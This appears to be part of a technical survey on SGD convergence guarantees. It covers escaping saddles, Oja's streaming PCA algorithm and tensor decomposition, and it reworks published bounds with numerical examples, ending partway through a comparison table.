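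In general, YYᵀ can get stuck on any selection of at most p eigenvectors with their positive eigenvalues, and only one selection is best (if there are no ties). This rules out the standard convergence proof, which relies on a function of the iterate that decreases in expectation at every step until the iterate is close to the solution. As De Sa and colleagues point out, such a function would imply fast convergence from every starting point, including the saddles. Noise might remove this obstacle, but their assumption only limits the noise from above, so it allows exact samples, and any theorem under it must allow for failure.

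### A progress quantity that starts near its maximum

The proof is easiest to follow for p = 1. Let u be the leading eigenvector of A, and let m(k) be the squared overlap of y with u after k steps. Success means m(k) ≥ 1 − ε for a chosen error ε. The eigengap Δ, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, determines how fast the overlap grows.

The obvious quantity to track is m itself, which does tend to rise for small η. But it starts at about 1/n and cannot exceed 1, so optional stopping would only show that success has a probability of about 1/n. De Sa and colleagues instead track

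h(k) = m(k) / (m(k) + (γ/n)(1 − m(k))).

(They call it τ_k, a letter that stands for escape times here.) The number γ is a rescaled step size, unrelated to the curvature γ of a saddle:

γ = 2nσ_a²(1 + ε)η / (Δε), with γ ≤ 1.

The function h stretches out small values of m. For n = 10⁴ and γ = 0.01, a typical start with m = 10⁻⁴ has h = 0.99. Failure means h ≤ ½, which happens here when m falls to about 10⁻⁶.

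This stretching has a cost. Because h is a concave function of m, fluctuations in m lower its expected value. De Sa and colleagues bound one step by

E[h(k+1) | F(k)] ≥ h(k)·[1 + 2η(Δ − ησ_a²n/γ)(1 − h(k)) − 2η²σ_a²].

The term with Δ is the gain from the eigengap, and both terms with σ_a² are losses from noise. The definition of γ makes the losses at most half the gain for as long as the run has not succeeded. Before success or failure, therefore,

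E[h(k+1) | F(k)] ≥ h(k)·[1 + ηΔ(1 − h(k))],

and h is a submartingale. Let τ be the first step at which either success or failure occurs. Optional stopping gives E[h(0)] ≤ E[h(τ)]. Since h(τ) is at most ½ after a failure and at most 1 otherwise,

P(failure first) ≤ 2(1 − E[h(0)]).

The right-hand side depends only on the random start and γ. For a uniformly random direction, n·m(0) behaves like the square of a standard Gaussian, and the bound is at most √(2πγ).

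To bound the time, the proof turns to 1 − h. Before failure h exceeds ½, so the expected value of 1 − h shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ½ηΔ per step. The logarithm is concave, so log(1 − h) falls by at least ½ηΔ per step on average, and log(1 − h(k)) + ½ηΔk is a supermartingale until τ. It starts below zero. Before success, 1 − h is at least γε/n. If this also holds at τ, optional stopping gives

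E[τ] ≤ (2/(ηΔ))·log(n/(γε)).

The published proof assumes this lower bound at τ, but the final step can overshoot the success threshold. Adding γε/n inside the logarithm of the supermartingale fixes the proof and increases the time bound by at most a factor of about two.

A run has not succeeded by step t only if failure came first or τ > t. Adding the two probabilities, and using Markov's inequality for P(τ > t), completes the proof. (The outline in the paper prints P(T ≤ t) where it means P(T > t), but the appendix has it right.)

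### The theorem in numbers

Substituting for η gives the rank-one case of their Theorem 1. The probability that Alecton has not succeeded by step t is at most

√(2πγ) + (4nσ_a²(1 + ε) / (Δ²γεt))·log(n/(γε)).

For higher ranks, h becomes a ratio of determinants, and a function without a simple formula replaces √(2πγ). The theorem then requires every sample to have rank one. Under that condition and with σ_a/Δ fixed, Alecton succeeds with constant probability within about np³·log(n)/ε steps. Earlier analyses required a computationally intensive first estimate, such as a singular value decomposition of averaged data, whereas Alecton starts from a random point. The guarantee covers reaching the solution by step t, but not staying there.

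With n = 10⁴, σ_a = Δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound on E[τ] is 709 million steps. If the allowed failure probability is 0.5, the √(2πγ) term uses 0.25 of it, which leaves 0.25 for Markov's inequality. This requires t to be about 2.8 billion steps. The best choice of γ reduces this to 2.3 billion.

Most of this comes from the tiny step size, 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Even with exact gradients, raising m from 10⁻⁴ to 0.9 takes 125 million steps of that size. With γ = 1 it would take 1.25 million, but the theorem gives no guarantee there because √(2π) is greater than 1.

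Reducing the failure probability δ in a single run takes far more steps than repeating independent runs, because γ must shrink like δ² and Markov's inequality adds another factor of 1/δ. For δ = 0.01, the single-run bound is over 400 trillion steps. Seven independent runs, each with failure probability 0.5, need only 20 billion steps in total, provided that one can recognise success.

The algorithm is much faster in experiments. De Sa and colleagues ran it on random matrices of rank 10 with n = 10⁴, using three kinds of sampling and a step size of 10⁻⁵, and on a matrix with n = 10⁶. They report convergence in on the order of n·log n steps, which is 92,000 for the smaller matrix and 14 million for the larger. If the smaller matrix had the scale of the example, a step size of 10⁻⁵ would correspond to γ = 2.2, which the theorem doesn't allow. They also ran ten million steps to find the leading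 singular vector of the Netflix Prize film ratings, a 17,770 by 480,189 table with about 110 million known entries. That many steps can sample at most 9% of the known entries. The theorem correctly predicts how the time grows with n, but its constants can't be used to plan a run.

The factor 1/ε in the bound is harder to avoid. De Sa and colleagues prove a lower bound for rank one, assuming that one step lengthens y by at most a factor of 1 + ηC and that the noise along some wrong eigenvector has variance at least σ². After K steps, the expected squared component along that eigenvector is at least

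1/(n + C²K/σ²),

whatever the step sizes. The error therefore falls no faster than 1/K, even though the overlap can grow exponentially early on. Nor does the result carry over to factorised problems with arbitrary constraints. De Sa and colleagues show that limiting each coordinate of y to the interval from −1 to 1 is enough to encode MAXCUT, an NP-complete graph problem, so fast convergence there would give an efficient algorithm for MAXCUT.

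### The random start and the noise

Noise does not help in this theorem. It enters only through the upper bound σ_a², and the result also holds for exact samples. The random start provides the initial overlap, the eigengap amplifies it, and the step size must be small enough that noise rarely destroys it.

But noise can also create overlap if it points in the right direction. The earlier diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 shows why direction matters when each sample is one random entry. The off-diagonal entries are zero, so a sample either stretches one coordinate or does nothing. A run that starts at (0, 1) therefore keeps a first coordinate of zero forever, despite the noise.

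Rotating the matrix by 45 degrees makes its diagonal entries 2.5 and its off-diagonal entries 1.5. The eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, and the leading eigenvector is now (1, 1)/√2. From the perpendicular start (1, −1)/√2, the four possible samples change the overlap by about 5η, −5η, 3η and −3η with equal probability. The overlap then follows the linear equation for a saddle, with growth rate 3 and noise variance 17. For η = 0.001, the overlap typically becomes large after about 980 steps. The same noise can also reduce the overlap, so a run that gains 3η in its first step may lose nearly all of it in the next.

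Noise acts like a starting overlap of at most about σ_a√(η/2Δ), while a random start supplies about 1/√n. In the example with n = 10⁴, these overlaps are 0.00015 and 0.01, so the start matters more. Noise contributes more at larger step sizes, so the start should matter less there. De Sa and colleagues observed this pattern with n = 10⁶, where the convergence time seemed to depend more on the start as they reduced η.

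The comparison also suggests that the failure bound is pessimistic. About 8% of random starts in the example have m below 10⁻⁶ and count as failures at step zero. The proof stops following a run at its first failure, but most of these runs would probably succeed a little later. With exact gradients, m grows from 10⁻⁶ to 0.9 in 176 million steps, only 40% more than from a typical start.

### Oja's algorithm

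For p = 1, Alecton is almost the same as an algorithm that Erkki Oja proposed in 1982 for principal component analysis (PCA), the task of finding the direction in which data vary most. In streaming PCA, data points x arrive one at a time and the algorithm discards each after use. Each sample matrix is A_t = xxᵀ, and its average is the covariance matrix Σ (for data with mean zero). Oja's algorithm repeats

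w ← (I + ηA_t)w,

and then scales w back to length 1. This is SGD for maximising wᵀΣw on the unit sphere. It stores a single vector of dimension d, whereas the usual method stores a d × d matrix. Write T for the number of samples, which equals the number of steps, v for the leading eigenvector, and ε for the squared error 1 − (wᵀv)².

If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, the leading eigenvector is not unique, but a vector that captures nearly the maximum variance is still a good answer. Shamir (2015), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for PCA*, proved the first guarantee for SGD in this case. If the initial squared overlap is at least 1/p, the variance that w captures falls short of the maximum by a fraction of order log(T)·b√(p/T), where b bounds the size of the samples relative to Σ. For a random start, p is of order d.

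The weakness is that the result guarantees success only with probability of order 1/p, or 1/d from a random start. Tracking the raw squared overlap in the Alecton proof would have led to the same weakness. To compensate, one can repeat the algorithm about d times and test the outputs on held-out data. Shamir also improves the start by applying an average of the first samples to a random vector. For fixed b, this takes on the order of d·log d extra samples, but it replaces the d in the success probability with log d times the numerical rank of Σ. The numerical rank is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue. Shamir suspected that the low probability was an artefact of his proof.

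### From constant to high probability

Jain, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Streaming PCA*, obtained a constant probability by no longer following w. In the first few steps, they note, a sample may leave w exactly perpendicular to v, and if all later samples equal Σ the run never recovers. A proof that measures progress from w alone must deal with this possibility at every step. They study the product of all the update matrices instead,

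B = (I + η_T A_T) ⋯ (I + η_1 A_1).

The output is Bw(0), rescaled. Since B doesn't depend on the random start, one can show that B stretches v much more than the perpendicular directions before drawing w(0). The draw fails only if w(0) is almost perpendicular to the direction that B maps onto v.

Let V bound the mean squared length of the noise (A_t − Σ)w for every unit vector w, and likewise for the transposed noise. With step sizes α/(Δ(β + t)), where β delays the decay, the squared error is at most

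C·(log(1/δ)/δ²)·[d(β/T)^(2α) + α²V/((2α − 1)Δ²T)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term in the brackets is what remains of the bad start, and the second is the effect of noise. For α = log d the first term soon becomes negligible, and the error falls like V/(Δ²T) up to a factor of log d. This nearly matches the standard guarantee for methods that store the whole matrix.

Jain and colleagues calculate that this improves on Alecton's bound by a factor of d, but the gain depends on how the noise is spread across the eigenvectors. If the noise is equally strong along all of them, V is about dσ_a² and the two bounds scale the same way. The factor of d appears when the noise along a single eigenvector can be as large as V allows.

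The constants are no more practical than Alecton's. For d = 10⁴, Δ = 1 and V = 10⁴, which corresponds to the earlier example, the general theorem with δ = ¼ and α = log d sets β to 6.8 billion and requires T > β. The paper's main theorem gives a β of 34 million for the same case, but it omits a factor of log(1 + δ/100) from the denominator of β. That factor appears in the general theorem, from which the main theorem supposedly follows.

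The dependence on δ is also poor. Going from δ = ¼ to δ = 0.01 multiplies the error bound by about 2,000, because the proof uses Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities. Running several copies on separate data is more efficient. Suppose each output is within distance r of v (up to sign) with probability ¾. Among 19 copies, the chance that fewer than ten are that close is below 1%. If at least ten are that close, any output within 2r of at least ten outputs (counting itself) is within 3r of v, because at least one of those ten must be within r of v. Jain and colleagues propose a similar rule based on the geometric median. The number of copies needed grows like log(1/δ).

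Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Approximation for Online Principal Component Estimation*, use a fixed step size inversely proportional to T (up to logarithms). They assume sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. From a uniformly random start, they bound the average of tan²θ, where θ is the angle between w and v, over an event of probability at least 1 − 2δ. The contribution of the start is at most a constant times

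(d²/δ⁴)·(1 − ηΔ)^(2T).

A worse start, corresponding to a smaller δ, enlarges a term that shrinks exponentially, so it adds only about log(1/δ)/(ηΔ) steps. But η must also shrink roughly like δ²/d to keep noise from overwhelming an unusually small initial overlap. When T is large enough that this condition doesn't matter, the error is within a factor of about log T of the lower bound for any method.

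In *First Efficient Convergence for Streaming k-PCA* (2016), Allen-Zhu and Li proved a near-optimal rate that no longer requires an eigengap and covers several directions at once. The running time contains a factor of k + 1/ε, where k is the number of directions. The k term comes from the initial escape and dominates when ε > 1/k. Their variant Oja++ starts with k/2 random columns and the rest at zero, then fills in k/4 more, k/8 more and so on in later stages. In *On the Optimality of the Oja's Algorithm for Online PCA* (2021), Liang proved a high-probability rate for sub-Gaussian data that matches the lower bound for offline PCA up to a constant, also without requiring an eigengap.

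Both results require samples of rank one, such as xxᵀ. Averaging a batch of data points produces matrices of higher rank. *Streaming k-PCA* (2021) gives a high-probability guarantee for such matrices, but only if there is an eigengap.

### The best current bound

Gu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates*, remove both restrictions for a single direction. They count an answer as correct if w has squared length at most ε in the span of all eigenvectors with eigenvalues below (1 − κ)λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and κ a chosen tolerance. Up to logarithms, Oja's algorithm needs

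V/(λ₁²κ²ε) + 1/κ

samples for a constant success probability. They also show that no algorithm can succeed with probability ⅔ on fewer than about V/(λ₁²κ²ε) samples in the worst case.

The proof compares the random product B with its average C, the same product with Σ in place of every sample. Writing q = V·Ση_t² for V times the sum of the squared step sizes, they show that

E‖B − C‖² ≤ (e^q − 1)‖C‖².

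When q is small, the relative difference between B and C is therefore small. C contains no noise, and repeated multiplication by I + ηΣ suppresses the unwanted eigenvectors exponentially. The sum of the step sizes must be large enough for this suppression, but the sum of their squares must be small enough to keep q low, so Gu and colleagues use a step size that decays like 1/t.

The proof doesn't require a bound on the size of individual samples, so a high-probability guarantee is difficult to get from a single run. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a sample's noise is large enough to overwrite w in one step is at most Vη_t². The expected number of such samples is therefore at most q, and a variance bound alone can't exclude them. For a single run, the number of samples in the theorem grows like 1/δ³, up to logarithmic factors.

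Gu and colleagues run about log(1/δ) copies on separate data, all from the same random starting matrix with about log(1/δ) columns. Each copy's final matrix should then be close to C times that shared start. The algorithm picks a copy that is close to at least half of the others and only then extracts a single direction from it. Taking a majority over the extracted directions wouldn't work, because without an eigengap two correct answers can be perpendicular. The number of samples grows with powers of log(1/δ), and the algorithm stores d·log²(1/δ) numbers, up to a constant.

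| | Probability of success from a random start | Eigengap needed | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Sa and colleagues, rank one | Constant | Yes | Fixed, γΔε/(2nσ_a²(1 + ε)) |
| Shamir | Order 1/d | No | Fixed, order 1/(b√(dT)) |
| Jain and colleagues | 1 − δ, error bound grows like log(1/δ)/δ² | Yes | α/(Δ(β + t)) |
| Li and colleagues | 1 − 2δ, for the average error on that event | Yes | Fixed, about 1/T |
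| Gu and colleagues, one run | 1 − δ, samples grow like 1/δ³ | No | log(1440d/(εδ³))/(κλ₁(β + t)) |
| Gu and colleagues, combined runs | 1 − δ, samples grow like powers of log(1/δ) | No | Order log(d/(εδ))/(κλ₁(β + j)) in round j |

Most of these step sizes depend on the eigengap or the largest eigenvalue, which a user rarely knows before seeing the data. Jain and colleagues describe this as assuming an oracle that sets the step size, and leave open how to choose it from the data.

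Gu and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for several directions. Existing bounds can also be loose for special data. *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* (2026) points out that most of them do not go to zero with the noise when the covariance matrix has exactly rank r, the number of directions sought. With r = 1, every data point is a multiple of v, so each update can only add to w along v. The samples still vary in size, but this noise cannot turn w away from the solution.

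## Tensor decomposition and general strict saddles

Unlike a matrix with an eigengap, which has one leading direction up to sign, an orthogonal tensor built from d components has d equally good directions, with strict saddles between them. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved that SGD with added noise escapes these saddles from any starting point in a polynomial number of steps. Their proof relies on the strict saddle property, which many other losses share, and later papers relaxed its assumptions and improved its rate.

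### A tensor with two components

A fourth-order tensor is an array of numbers with four indices. Orthogonal tensor decomposition is the task of recovering d perpendicular unit vectors a₁, …, a_d in d dimensions from the tensor whose (i, j, k, l) entry is the sum over m of a_m(i)·a_m(j)·a_m(k)·a_m(l). This tensor determines the vectors up to order and sign. Two indices would not be enough, because the sum of a_m a_mᵀ is the identity matrix for every choice of such vectors.

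To find one component, we can minimise

f(u) = −Σ (a_m · u)⁴

over unit vectors u. Suppose d = 2 and the components are the coordinate axes. With u = (cos θ, sin θ), the loss is −(3 + cos 4θ)/4. It reaches its minimum, −1, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which are the two components and their negatives. Halfway between neighbouring solutions the loss is −½, its gradient is zero and its curvature is −4.

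These stationary points must exist because of symmetry. Swapping the two components leaves the loss unchanged and maps the point at 45° to itself, but it reverses the direction of travel along the circle there. The slope at 45° therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

In d dimensions, every stationary point has k nonzero coordinates along the components, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k. The points with k = 1 are the solutions. For larger k, the loss curves downwards with curvature 8/k in k − 1 directions and upwards with curvature 4/k in the other d − k. The weakest downward curvature at any saddle is therefore 8/d. With ten components, 20 of the 59,048 stationary points are minima.

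When the components are found one at a time, errors in the first affect the search for the next. Ge and colleagues therefore also propose a loss for d unit vectors at once, which penalises pairs of vectors that overlap with the same component. Reordering the vectors or flipping their signs leaves the loss unchanged, so for d = 10 it has about 3.7 billion global minima.

Such tensors arise in independent component analysis, where an observer records mixtures y = Σ x_m a_m of independent signals. If each signal x_m is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of (u · y)⁴ over recordings is 3 − 2Σ(a_m · u)⁴ for any unit vector u. Minimising this average therefore finds a component. SGD can compute a stochastic gradient from one recording, so it never has to store the d⁴ entries of the tensor.

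This example also shows why one might add noise. With two signals and u at 45°, half of the recordings are parallel to u, and their gradients change only its length. The other half are perpendicular to u and have zero gradient. If SGD rescales u to length 1 after each step, it stays at this saddle forever, even though its gradients are noisy. Ge and colleagues add a random vector n(t), uniform on the unit sphere, to every stochastic gradient g(t):

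w(t+1) = w(t) − η(g(t) + n(t)).

The noise then has a component along every direction, whatever the data.

### The strict-saddle property

Having only strict saddles is not enough for a bound on the escape time, because their downward curvature could be arbitrarily weak. Ge and colleagues therefore attach constants to the definition. A loss has the strict-saddle property with constants (α, γ, ε, r) if every point satisfies at least one of three conditions:

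1. The gradient has length at least ε.
2. The Hessian has an eigenvalue of −γ or below.
3. The point is within r of a local minimum, and the loss curves upwards by at least α in every direction throughout the ball of radius 2r around that minimum.

(The original notation for r is δ, but δ is the failure probability here.) The circle example has this property with α = γ = 2, ε = ½ and r = 7.5°, or about 0.13 radians. The downward curvature is at least 2 within 15° of a saddle, as is the upward curvature within 15° of a minimum. The slope is at least ½ everywhere else, and also between 7.5° and 15° from a minimum.

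The strict saddle definition excludes losses with flat regions or curved valleys of minima, including even the scalar factorised model. The joint tensor loss has isolated minima, and Ge and colleagues prove that its strict saddle constants shrink no faster than a power of 1/d.

### Noisy SGD reaches a local minimum

The theorem assumes a bounded loss, bounded gradient noise, and Lipschitz gradients and Hessians. A function is Lipschitz if its change between two points is at most a constant times the distance between them. If the step size η is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ noisy SGD comes within about √η of a local minimum in about log(1/δ)/η² steps, up to further logarithmic factors.

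The proof tracks the loss through the three parts of the space. Where the gradient norm exceeds about √η, one step lowers the expected loss by at least order η², even after accounting for the increase caused by noise. Near a minimum, the upward curvature keeps the iterate close long enough to complete the argument.

The saddles take more work, since noise also raises the loss there. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in each of d directions. In a direction that curves upwards, the iterate settles into a jitter that adds about ησ²/4 to the expected loss, whatever the curvature. The same noise in the downward direction lowers it by

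(ησ²/4)·((1 + ηγ)²ᵗ − 1)

after t steps. The gain exceeds the cost of the other d − 1 directions once (1 + ηγ)²ᵗ > d, or after about log(d)/(2ηγ) steps. Ge and colleagues prove that the expected loss falls by order η within order 1/η steps, up to logarithms. This again averages η² per step.

Let τ be the time when SGD first gets close to a local minimum, and suppose the expected loss falls by at least cη² per step until then. Then the loss plus cη²t, stopped at τ, is a supermartingale. If the loss always lies between −M and M, optional stopping gives E[τ] ≤ 2M/(cη²), with a small correction for a saddle escape in progress. This bound holds from every starting point, so applying it over successive blocks of steps gives a high-probability bound.

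### Dependence on the dimension

Most later papers count the steps to an approximate second-order stationary point, which requires two things:

‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(∇²f(w)) ≥ −√(ρε).

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and ρ is the Hessian's Lipschitz constant. If a loss has the strict-saddle property and ε is small enough, such a point meets neither of the first two conditions of the definition, so it must be close to a local minimum. In the circle example, ρ = 16 and any ε below ¼ is small enough.

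For this target, the method of Ge and colleagues needs about ε^(−8) steps times a power of d. Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019) put the exponent of d at eight or more in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*. The calculation for a single saddle does not explain such a large factor. With η = 0.01 and γ = 1, noise in a million directions adds only about 700 steps. The power of d comes from the small step size the proof requires.

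Jin and colleagues removed the polynomial dependence on dimension for a version of GD in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017). Their algorithm follows the exact gradient and adds a small random displacement only when the gradient is small. It needs about ε^(−2)·log⁴(d) steps. For a million parameters, log⁴(d) is about 36,000, whereas d⁸ is 10⁴⁸. They showed that the starting points from which GD remains stuck near a saddle form a very thin set, so a random displacement is unlikely to land in it. In 2019 they extended the approach to SGD with added noise, with a bound of about ε^(−4) steps. The bound is d times larger if the gradients of individual samples are not Lipschitz.

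### Sampling noise in place of added noise

In practice, SGD users seldom add noise to the gradient. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, asked whether sampling noise is enough. Let v(w) be the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w. They assume that for some constant c > 0 and every w,

E[(v(w) · g(w))²] > c,

where g(w) is the stochastic gradient. They call this assumption correlated negative curvature. It places no condition on the noise in other directions, but it fails where the noise along v vanishes, as at the saddle with two signals and in the deep linear networks discussed later.

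Their first algorithm takes exact gradient steps with η = 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. When the gradient is small, it takes one SGD step with a different step size, then returns to exact gradients for a fixed number of steps, of order L/(√ρ·ε^(2/5)) up to logarithms. The algorithm looks for downward curvature of at least γ = √ρ·ε^(2/5), so this number is the usual escape time 1/(ηγ).

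The probability bound comes from accounting for the loss. Call an iterate bad if its gradient is large or its downward curvature is at least γ. At a bad iterate the expected loss falls by at least some amount G per step, on average over an escape. Elsewhere it rises by at most δG/2. The total fall cannot exceed the initial loss minus its minimum, F, so the average probability that an iterate is bad is at most

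F/(GT) + δ/2

over T steps. With T = 2F/(δG) this equals δ. The algorithm returns one of its T iterates at random, and that iterate is bad with probability at most δ.

Daneshmand and colleagues describe this as a high-probability result, but G shrinks in proportion to the failure probability δ, so the number of steps grows like 1/δ². Reducing δ from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many steps. The number of steps scales with ε as about ε^(−2), as for Jin and colleagues, but the curvature guarantee is weaker. At ε = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 1, the remaining downward curvature can be as large as 0.01, compared with 0.003 for the usual target.

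They also prove a bound for plain SGD, which uses neither exact gradients nor added noise. It reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε and downward curvature at most of order ε in about ε^(−10) steps. This was the first such result for SGD without added noise, but the bound is far too weak to predict training times, since even ε = 0.1 gives 10 billion steps before counting constant factors.

Neither bound contains d explicitly. Fang and colleagues object that c can depend on it. Noise spread evenly over a sphere has variance of order 1/d along any one direction, so c shrinks like 1/d and the dimension returns through the powers of 1/c. (They convert the result for plain SGD to dε^(−10) in one place and to d⁴ε^(−5) in another. Both grow with d.)

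Whether the bounds are independent of dimension is therefore partly an empirical question. Daneshmand and colleagues proved their assumption for learning half-spaces, a simple classification problem, and measured stochastic gradients in neural networks. The component of these gradients along the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues did not shrink with the width or depth of the network, whereas evenly spread noise falls off like 1/d. The variance along an eigenvector also grew with the size of its eigenvalue. If this variance is proportional to the downward curvature γ, the effective starting displacement σ√(η/2γ) is the same for every γ, although SGD still takes longer to escape a shallow saddle than a steep one.

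### Two runs with the same samples

Fang and colleagues prove a high-probability bound for SGD that depends only logarithmically on d. Their method divides training into rounds. Each round starts at a point x₀ and runs SGD until it leaves the ball of radius b around x₀, and then a new round starts. If SGD is still in the ball after a fixed number of steps, the method stops and returns the average of that round's iterates. The rounds affect only when the method stops and what it returns, not the SGD steps themselves.

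Suppose that at x₀ the loss curves downwards with curvature at least γ along a unit eigenvector e. (Fang and colleagues write δ₂ for γ.) The bad region is the ball, and τ is the first step outside it. The proof divides time into blocks of length

K = (2/(ηγ))·log(24√d/η)

and shows that SGD leaves within a block with probability at least 0.3 from any starting point.

It begins by comparing two runs. One starts at u and the other at u + qe, and both use the same samples. At a saddle with Gaussian noise we could calculate the distribution of a single run, but a general loss has no such formula. The difference z between the two runs is easier to follow, because most of the noise cancels. It satisfies

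z(k+1) = (I − ηH)z(k) + ηD(k)z(k) + ηζ(k),

where H is the Hessian at x₀. The matrix D(k) accounts for the change in the Hessian inside the ball and has norm at most ρb. The remaining noise ζ(k) has mean zero, and its length is at most 2L‖z(k)‖. Every term therefore scales with z, and two runs that start very close together receive almost identical noise.

The matrix I − ηH stretches z along e by a factor of at least 1 + ηγ per step. To separate this growth from the errors, the proof divides z(k) by the growth it would have without them. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then shows that, with probability at least 0.9, the rescaled difference keeps more than half of its initial component along e throughout the block. The estimates must hold at every step, including those after an exit, so Fang and colleagues let z continue to grow after the exit along the linear equation without noise, rather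 than freezing it.

By the end of a block, the growth factor is at least 6b/q for any q ≥ q₀, where

q₀ = ησ/(4√d)

and σ bounds the length of the gradient noise. If neither run had left, they would be more than 3b apart. But two points in a ball of radius b are at most 2b apart. At least one run must therefore leave within K steps, with probability at least 0.9.

### The thin set of bad starts

Call a starting point bad if SGD leaves the ball within K steps with probability at most 0.4. Suppose u and u + qe were both bad for some q ≥ q₀. Each run would then stay in the ball for all K steps with probability at least 0.6, so both would stay with probability at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. But the comparison of the two runs bounds this probability by 0.1, so the two points cannot both be bad.

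Every line parallel to e therefore meets the set of bad starts within a stretch no longer than q₀. The set may extend across the ball in all other directions and may bend, but it is extremely thin along the downward one. (The proof sketch in the paper leaves out the factor η in q₀, but the full proof has it.)

One SGD step is usually enough to leave a set this thin. A step from u moves it by −η times the stochastic gradient, so it lands in the bad set only if the gradient falls in a copy of that set enlarged by a factor of 1/η, which has width σ/(4√d). Fang and colleagues assume that a stochastic gradient falls in any set this thin with probability at most ¼, and they call such noise dispersive. Gaussian noise with total variance σ² satisfies this assumption because its standard deviation is σ/√d in each direction, and an interval a quarter of a standard deviation wide has probability at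 most 0.1.

From any point in the ball, then, the first step avoids the bad set with probability at least ¾, and from there SGD leaves with probability more than 0.4. The product is at least 0.3. Each further block starts with a fresh noisy step, so repeated trials give

P(τ > NK) ≤ 0.7ᴺ.

After thirteen blocks, the failure probability is below 1%. The exit time is therefore of order 1/(ηγ), or 1/(ηδ₂) in the paper's notation, up to logarithms in d, 1/η and 1/δ.

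For the one-dimensional saddle with η = 0.01 and γ = 1, the formula gives about 20,000 steps, if we ignore the much stricter conditions that the theorem places on η. The true figure for Gaussian noise was 703. Most of the gap comes from repeating whole blocks, as it did with coin-toss noise. But for a million parameters the formula gives only 38,000 steps, less than twice as many as for one.

Sampling from a finite dataset never satisfies the dispersive assumption as stated when there are two or more parameters. At any given w, a finite training set has only finitely many possible stochastic gradients, so one can choose a direction that is not parallel to the difference between any two of them. No line in that direction contains more than one of these gradients, so the set of them counts as thin along it, yet the stochastic gradient is certain to fall in the set. Fang and colleagues claim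 that the assumption holds for an unlimited stream of samples, and more generally one can satisfy it by adding noise. Because the proof uses the assumption only at the first step of each block, their second algorithm adds Gaussian noise just once every K steps and uses plain SGD in between.

### From one escape to the total cost

The total number of steps depends on how much each round lowers the loss. If the gradient alone moves the iterate a distance b in K₀ steps, the average gradient must be at least b/(ηK₀), so the movement lowers the loss by at least b²/(ηK₀). Fang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, noise reduces this decrease by no more than a factor of seven.

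With b of order ε^(1/2), η of order ε^(3/2) and K₀ of order ε^(−2), up to logarithms, SGD can escape downward curvature of order √ε within one round. Each round that ends with an exit lowers the loss by about ε^(3/2), so there are at most about ε^(−3/2) such rounds. Multiplying by K₀ gives about ε^(−3.5) steps in total. For ε = 0.01 and all constants equal to 1, this means 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps.

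Many researchers had expected ε^(−4) steps, because the standard analysis needs a smaller step size. It allows for noise raising the loss by about η²Lσ²/2 at every step, while the gradient lowers it by ηε². The gradient's effect is larger only if η is of order ε² or less, and the loss then falls by about ε⁴ per step.

Fang and colleagues avoid this restriction by separating the upward and downward directions of the Hessian at x₀. In upward directions, the curvature keeps pulling the iterate back, so noise raises the loss by a total of only about ησ² over the whole round, up to logarithmic factors. They prove this by comparing SGD with noiseless GD on the quadratic approximation. In downward directions, noise doesn't raise the loss of the quadratic approximation, and the changing Hessian adds only a curvature of order √ε, so noise raises the true loss by about η²√ε·σ² per step. Both estimates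 allow η to be of order ε^(3/2).

If SGD stays in the ball for a whole round, the downward curvature at x₀ is probably too weak to push it out. The proof then shows that the average of the round's iterates has a gradient of order ε and downward curvature of at most 17√(ρε). Dividing the total failure probability among the rounds increases the step count only slightly, because the step count depends on that probability logarithmically.

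Other methods need fewer steps because they change the gradient estimate. SPIDER, a variance-reduction method that uses differences between successive stochastic gradients, needs about ε^(−3) steps. Fang and colleagues conjecture that SGD cannot improve on ε^(−3.5) without variance reduction. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) instead uses stochastic gradients to search explicitly for a downward direction, which reduces the power of log d compared with SGD that relies on added noise.

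### Avoiding saddles with no time limit

An older line of research proves that SGD converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. Pemantle showed this in 1990 for processes whose noise has a component in every direction. Brandière and Duflo (1996) needed noise only along the unstable directions. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos et al., 2020) proves it for SGD with a wide range of shrinking step sizes.

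These theorems let the step size shrink to zero because SGD with a fixed step size and persistent noise doesn't converge to any point. A shrinking step size can also make escape extremely slow. At the linear saddle with step size a/t at step t, the displacement grows only like t^(aγ). With aγ = 0.1, a hundredfold increase takes around 10²⁰ steps, which is too many to run in practice, even though SGD avoids the saddle with probability 1.

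If the noise vanishes at the saddle, escape has to rely partly on a random starting point. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) studies a method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. Every coordinate of the gradient is zero at a stationary point, so a run that starts there never moves. The paper proves that the combinations of starting point and coordinate choices that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero. The theorem requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle to be nonzero, which excludes factorised models with flat directions.

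*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du et al., 2017) constructs losses on which GD from a random start approaches a series of saddles, passing closer to each than to the one before, and the total time grows exponentially with the dimension. GD with added noise needs only polynomial time on the same losses, because fresh noise displaces it at each saddle before it escapes.

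| | Assumption beyond smoothness | Noise | Probability | Steps, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Strict-saddle property, bounded loss | Sampling noise plus noise on a sphere | 1 − δ | ε^(−8) times a power of d |
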